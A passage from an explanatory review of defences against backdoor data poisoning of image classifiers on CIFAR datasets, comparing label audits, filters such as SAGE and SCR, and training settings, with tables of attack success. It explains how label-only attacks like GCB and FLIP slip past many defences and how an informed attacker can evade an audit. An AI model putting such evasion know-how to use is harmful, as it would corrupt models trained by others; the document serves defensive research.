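After the audit, two further attacks, car to truck and cat to dog, still succeeded 24.6% and 24.4% of the time. The success rate was therefore about a quarter on three of the four pairs. For cat to dog, a small part of that rate is ordinary confusion between the two animals.

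The results probably differ because some dogs look like cats and no truck looks like a deer. Dey and Islam counted the images in each class whose neighbours are mostly from the other class. They found 265 such dogs among the cats, 82 cats among the dogs, 72 cars among the trucks and no trucks among the deer. The count did not predict how much of the attack would survive, which was almost the same for 72 images as for 265. A count of zero may mean that the audit will work completely, but Dey and Islam tested only one of the 29 ordered pairs of classes, out of 90 in CIFAR-10, that have a count of zero.

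These results also come from only one dataset, one architecture, one working trigger and one number of false labels. CIFAR-10 is a favourable case, because a simple vote among neighbours in DINOv2's feature space already classifies its images with 96.3% accuracy, better than the ResNet-32 that the audit is protecting. DINOv2 might help much less with medical scans or satellite images, where a trainer would have more need to buy labels.

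### Detection scores and an attacker who knows the audit

Confident Learning is a standard method for finding label errors from a model's predicted probabilities. Dey and Islam ran it on the same DINOv2 features and had every method delete the same number of images, so that only the choice of images differed.

| Test | AUROC, dog to cat | Average precision, dog to cat | Attack success, dog to cat | Average precision, truck to deer | Attack success, truck to deer |
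|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour test | 0.967 | 0.35 | 53.6% | 0.61 | 8.6% |
| Class-average test | 0.951 | 0.73 | 25.7% | 0.98 | 0.2% |
| Confident Learning | 0.959 | 0.35 | 67.3% | 0.58 | 51.3% |

For dogs and cats, a trainer who chose by AUROC would prefer Confident Learning to the class-average test, and the attack would then succeed 2.6 times as often. AUROC depends on the ranking of all 50,000 images, most of which are easy to rank, whereas deletion removes only the first few thousand. Average precision is a better guide but can also mislead. For trucks, it was nearly the same for Confident Learning and the neighbour test, yet one left six times as much of the attack as the other.

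Dey and Islam report smaller reversals between variants of their own tests, such as 25.7% against 23.0%. These reversals could be due to chance, since repeated runs of the dog attack varied by about as much.

They also gave the attacker the defender's encoder and scoring code. On the dog attack, with a strict limit on false alarms, the otherwise better class-average test then found only 1.4% of the false labels, while the cruder neighbour test found 58.5%. Switching to the neighbour test barely protected the retrained network, though. When the defender deleted 5% of the data, the neighbour test caught 45% of these labels and the class-average test caught 28%, but the attack still succeeded 22% of the time with the neighbour test and 24% with the class-average test.

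The audit still had some value here, because hiding from it weakened the attacks. With no defence, the hidden versions of the dog attack succeeded less than 30% of the time, compared with 94.7% for the original. The truck attack's success rate fell from 99.9% to 1.7% under even a loose requirement to stay hidden. These figures may overstate the audit's value, since this attacker could choose which labels to change but could not redo the rest of FLIP to account for the audit.

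### GCB against defences designed for altered images

Nobody appears to have run this audit against GCB, the label-only attack that uses a generative network to find its trigger. Xu and colleagues tested GCB on CIFAR-10 against nine other defences. The table shows attack success after each defence, with the stamp-and-relabel patch attack and FLIP for comparison. It uses the paper's abbreviations for the defences.

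| Defence | Patch | FLIP | GCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 86.3% | 100% |
| ABL | 72.5% | 99.0% | 100% |
| D-BR | 1.5% | 22.1% | 100% |
| CLP | 4.5% | 20.6% | 100% |
| EP | 12.7% | 80.9% | 100% |
| NAB | 0.3% | 70.2% | 100% |
| ASD | 2.1% | 62.2% | 100% |
| MSPC | 0.3% | 17.2% | 23.9% |
| ReBack | 4.3% | 39.7% | 71.6% |
| PIPD | 0.5% | 66.9% | 87.7% |

Xu and colleagues found only MSPC effective against GCB, and even MSPC left almost a quarter of the attack intact. They attribute GCB's resistance to its feature being much weaker in the relabelled training images than in the images the attacker submits later, so a defence that relies on the feature looking alike in both sets will miss the connection.

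Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) fails for a related reason. It assumes that a trigger is easier to learn than a real object, so it isolates the examples that a network learns fastest and then trains the network to forget them. But networks learn GCB's relabelled images slowly. ABL's result is still weak evidence about GCB in particular, because in this test ABL also did almost nothing against the ordinary patch and cut clean accuracy to 41%.

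Three older methods that examine a trained model or its inputs did no better:

- **Neural Cleanse** searches for a small pattern that turns every image into one class. GCB changes the whole image in a way that depends on the image, and the poisoned model's score stayed below the usual alarm level.
- **STRIP** disturbs each incoming image and checks whether the prediction is suspiciously stable. Images with and without GCB's trigger gave similar results.
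- **Fine-pruning** removes neurons that ordinary images seldom use. GCB's success did not change on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it fell at first and then rose sharply as the pruning went on.

Xu and colleagues tested GCB, which only adds wrong labels, against five methods for training on noisy labels. GCB still succeeded 100% of the time on CIFAR-10 with every method, while on CIFAR-100 its success rate fell from 96.7% to between 78% and 94%. These methods assume that label errors are random, but the network learns the same rule from all of GCB's errors. The methods worked better against a version of FLIP with an optimised trigger, and the best of them cut its success rate on CIFAR-10 from 78% to 9%.

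CleanLab, the software for Confident Learning, also failed to detect GCB's false labels, because the model was at least as confident about them as about many correct ones. Xu and colleagues limit this result to their own model, data and settings. Comparing each image with its neighbours in a frozen encoder's features might well work better, since a horse labelled "airplane" should still be close to other horses. But even an audit that caught 90% of 450 false labels would leave 45, and GCB succeeded 98.5% of the time with 45. Those 45 were the labels best suited to the attack, so 45 left at random might be less effective.

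### Defences that do stop label-only attacks

The supplementary tests by Xu and colleagues gave more encouraging results than those in their main table. In one set, the trainer used 2,500 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, equal to 5% of the training set, to repair the poisoned network. Two of the seven methods tested, FT-SAM and SAU, stand out. FT-SAM continues training on these images, favouring solutions that tolerate small changes to the weights. SAU looks for small image changes that mislead the network and trains it to withstand them.

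| Attack on CIFAR-10 | No defence | FT-SAM | SAU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, wrong labels | 73.8% | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| Blended picture, wrong labels | 94.1% | 51.8% | 32.2% |
| Stripes, correct labels | 80.4% | 49.5% | 0.8% |
| FLIP | 86.3% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| GCB | 100% | 1.8% | 5.4% |

FT-SAM almost eliminated both label-only attacks and left clean accuracy at about 93%. It was much less effective against attacks that used blended images or stripes. SAU was effective against the stripe attack, but clean accuracy in that case fell from 93.7% to 85.8%.

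On CIFAR-100, two defences stopped GCB without any trusted labels. One of them, DBD, first learns features from the images alone and uses the labels only afterwards. It cut the attack's success rate from 96.7% to 1.3% but lowered clean accuracy by eight points. The other, designed by some of the researchers who built GCB, checks the data with the public model CLIP. It cut the success rate to 0.0% and lowered clean accuracy by less than two points. Like Dey and Islam's audit, both defences rely on features learned without the false labels.

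DBD also shows the limits of ignoring labels. Attacks using blended pictures still succeeded 97.3% of the time, and those using stripes 92.2%, presumably because these triggers are in the images, so the model still learns them without labels. The CLIP-based filter held all nine attacks in that comparison to 0.5% or less, including the stripes with correct labels, but the comparison did not include FLIP or Narcissus.

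### Altered images with correct labels

Human review seems to be a weak defence against these attacks. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite an experiment in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks. The annotators missed over 86% of the altered images that still had correct labels.

Automatic checks often need images known to be clean, and they can fail if a poisoned image is included by mistake. One detector looks for unusual fine detail, which many faint triggers add, and learns what is normal from 100 clean examples. According to earlier work that Han and colleagues cite, a single poisoned image among the 100 made the detector worse than guessing.

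SAGE uses fewer examples and includes known poison among them. On CIFAR-10 the trainer starts with 22 verified images, made up of two clean ones from each class and two altered ones from the target class. A network trained on CIFAR-100 turns each image into features, and every other training image $i$ gets the score

$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau\, \text{sim}(i,j)}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau\, \text{sim}(i,j)}}$$

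The sum runs over the verified images, $g_j$ is 1 for an altered image and 0 for a clean one, $\text{sim}(i,j)$ is the similarity between the features of images $i$ and $j$, and $\tau$ controls how much the closest matches dominate. The trainer deletes images that score at least 0.5. With $\tau = 13$, an image with similarity 0.6 to all 20 clean examples and 0.9 to the two altered ones scores 0.83, so the trainer deletes it. If its similarity to the altered ones is 0.75 instead, it scores 0.41 and stays.

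Han and colleagues tested Narcissus, which computes a trigger that makes images look more typical of the target class, and three versions of the attack from *Wicked Oddities*, which adds a fixed trigger to unusual images. Each attack altered 500 images, a tenth of one class. The table gives attack success, and its last row gives the range of clean accuracy across the four attacks.

| Attack | No defence | SAGE | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | Confusion training | FLARE |
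|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 13.1% | 4.3% | 12.4% | 9.9% | 4.5% |
| Patch on unusual images | 89.7% | 27.2% | 89.2% | 89.6% | 80.7% | 7.0% |
| Blended picture on unusual images | 93.8% | 46.2% | 93.8% | 56.1% | 56.8% | 10.2% |
| Stripes on unusual images | 93.7% | 34.0% | 93.8% | 76.1% | 76.1% | 7.2% |
| Clean accuracy | 94.5–95.2% | 92.8–94.9% | 90.2–94.7% | 90.5–94.3% | 91.5–94.8% | 45.9–55.1% |

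SAGE has the best overall balance. FLARE suppresses the attacks further, but only by deleting so much data that the classifier is hardly usable. Attacks still succeed 27% to 46% of the time against SAGE, which is far from safe, and three older methods suppressed Narcissus more than SAGE did, with some loss of accuracy.

The accuracy figures may also hide damage to one class. With Narcissus, SAGE lowered average accuracy by 2.4 points. If the deletions fell mostly on the target class, that class could have lost up to 24 points, but Han and colleagues don't report accuracy by class. They also did not test SAGE against an attacker who knows about it, or with a mistake in the verified set. A trainer who has two confirmed poisoned images already knows that somebody is attacking, so SAGE is more useful for cleaning up after an incident than for routine checks.

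### A filter that needs only clean examples

*SCR* (2026) describes a filter for trainers who have not caught any poison but do have 30 trusted images of each class. It first trains a network on the suspect data. For each training image, it finds the mixture of trusted images from the same class that best matches the image's features, and subtracts it:

$$r_i = h_i - \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, h_j^{\text{trusted}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} \ge 0,\quad \sum_j \alpha_{ij} = 1$$

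The remainder $r_i$ contains whatever the trusted images cannot explain. A large remainder alone is weak evidence of a trigger, because it might come from an odd camera angle. The filter therefore looks for a class in which many remainders point the same way, as they should if the images share a trigger. If one class stands out strongly from the others, the filter deletes the images in it that lie furthest along the shared direction.

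The researchers tested twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, including four that used correct labels, and nine attacks each on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. The filter caught at least 98% of the altered images in every test. After retraining, attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time on average. When the researchers instead deleted the same number of images at random, the average success rate was 94% on CIFAR-10, 67% on CIFAR-100 and 60% on Tiny-ImageNet. On unpoisoned data, the filter flagged no classes and deleted no images.

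On CIFAR-10, the filter wrongly deleted an average of 2% of clean images. It deletes images only from classes it flags, so if it flags one class, that 2% is roughly 1,000 images, or a fifth of the class. This seems to do little harm, as accuracy on the target class after retraining was 93.0%, almost the same as with unpoisoned data.

These results are much better than SAGE's, but the attacks were different. The tests did not include Narcissus or any label-only attack, and those on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet included only one of the four clean-label attacks. The design also assumes a single target class. When the researchers removed the step that compares classes, the false-alarm rate rose to between 47% and 63%, so an attack with several target classes might seriously weaken the defence.

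A bigger gap is that neither SCR nor SAGE was tested against backdoors that use very few altered images. Altered images made up at least about 9% of the images with the target label in every test of SCR, and 10% in SAGE's backdoor tests. Narcissus and *Checkerboard* each succeeded with 25 altered images or fewer, about 0.5% of a class. A method that looks for a direction shared by many images could easily miss so few. The trusted set also grows with the number of classes, from 300 images on CIFAR-10 to 3,000 on CIFAR-100 and 6,000 on Tiny-ImageNet. The last two are each 6% of the training set.

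### Training settings that raise the attacker's costs

Mithridates, a defence by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, aims to increase the amount of poisoned data that any backdoor needs. Developers already search for the training settings, such as batch size and learning rate, that give the best accuracy. With Mithridates, they also poison a copy of the data with a large, easily learned patch and look for settings that keep accuracy high while making the patch hard to learn.

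Resistance is measured as the share of the data an attacker must alter to reach about half of the backdoor's maximum success. The trainer doesn't need to guess which attack will come, since any realistic trigger should be harder to learn than the test patch. On CIFAR-10, the chosen settings also made other attacks harder. The image counts are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Backdoor | Images needed, ordinary settings | Images needed, resistant settings | Loss of clean accuracy |
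|---|---|---|---|
| Large test patch | 3 | 16 | 2.8 points |
| Narcissus, with a stronger trigger than the original | 9 | 33 | 3.5 points |
| One pixel | 97 | 294 | 2.5 points |
| Pattern that moves and changes size | 128 | 388 | 3.1 points |
| One trigger with two target classes | 27 | 72 | 3.3 points |

An attacker with one account and a quota of ten pictures could have carried out the Narcissus attack before the change but not after it. An employee who supplies all the pictures of one class could still alter the 33 it then required. Stronger settings lowered accuracy by 15 points when they raised the number of altered pictures needed for the test patch about ninefold, and by 42 points when they raised it a hundredfold.

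Accuracy falls most on rare classes, because the settings work by making the network less responsive to small groups of unusual examples. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov cut the number of cat pictures to 500 and found that the resistant settings lowered accuracy on cats. They didn't test label-only attacks.

The main advantage is that the trainer keeps the same software and changes only its settings.

### How far the results can be compared

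Results for the same defence can differ widely between papers. *SCR* and Han and colleagues both tested FLARE and SPECTRE on CIFAR-10 with stripes on 500 images of one class. In *SCR*, FLARE detected 97% of the altered images with no false alarms, and SPECTRE detected 99.8%. In Han and colleagues' tests, FLARE removed so much clean data that accuracy fell to 49%, and the attack still succeeded 76% of the time after SPECTRE was applied. The attackers chose their images differently in the two papers, and *SCR* supplied SPECTRE with the target class and the number of altered images, which may explain some of the gap.

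Most of the 183 papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed tested defences only against attacks that change both the image and its label. Few tested attacks that leave the label correct, and almost none tested an attacker who knows the defence. Few reported running time or memory use. Around 60% of the defences work on a finished model, although a trainer who receives data from strangers could act before the model is finished.

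Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, using four architectures and five attacks, including Narcissus. Results varied widely with the setup. On harder datasets and against stealthier attacks, the defences they re-examined performed substantially worse than the original papers had reported.

By these standards, Dey and Islam's study is unusually informative because they retrained the network, reported the running time and tested an informed attacker, though only on CIFAR-10. None of the newer filters described here has results on full-size photographs, so their detection rates are best read as results for small pictures.

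### What a trainer can do

The trainer's main advantage against annotators is that they leave the images intact. A label audit with a public encoder takes little time. In Dey and Islam's timings, the audit and the final training run together took 1.08 times as long as training alone, while SPECTRE took 2 times as long as training alone because it needs a trained network first. Dey and Islam deleted the flagged images, of which there were about 3,000, but a trainer could show them to a reviewer instead. Most of the wrong labels would be obvious to the reviewer, who could correct them and keep the images.

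The trainer should also label a few thousand images in-house. With 2,500 such images, FT-SAM nearly removed the FLIP and GCB backdoors on CIFAR-10, including those from GCB labels that CleanLab had missed. Having several people label each image independently makes it harder for one annotator to get false labels into the data.

The same label checks can also catch a provider who supplies images with false labels, as long as the trigger doesn't distort the encoder's output. The CLIP-based filter's results on patches and blended pictures suggest that the trigger usually won't.

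Providers who keep the labels correct are harder to stop. The trainer can limit how much data comes from each provider, choose resistant settings and run a filter such as SCR, but no test described here shows that a filter catches 20 or 25 altered images in a class of thousands. Getting each class from several providers would help, because one provider's altered images would make up a smaller share of it.

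The filters need trusted images of every class. When one person supplies all the images of a class, that person may be the attacker, so the filters have no trusted images of it. A company with a face-recognition door could solve this by photographing its employees itself, but the builder of a plant classifier would have to send someone to the region where the plant grows.
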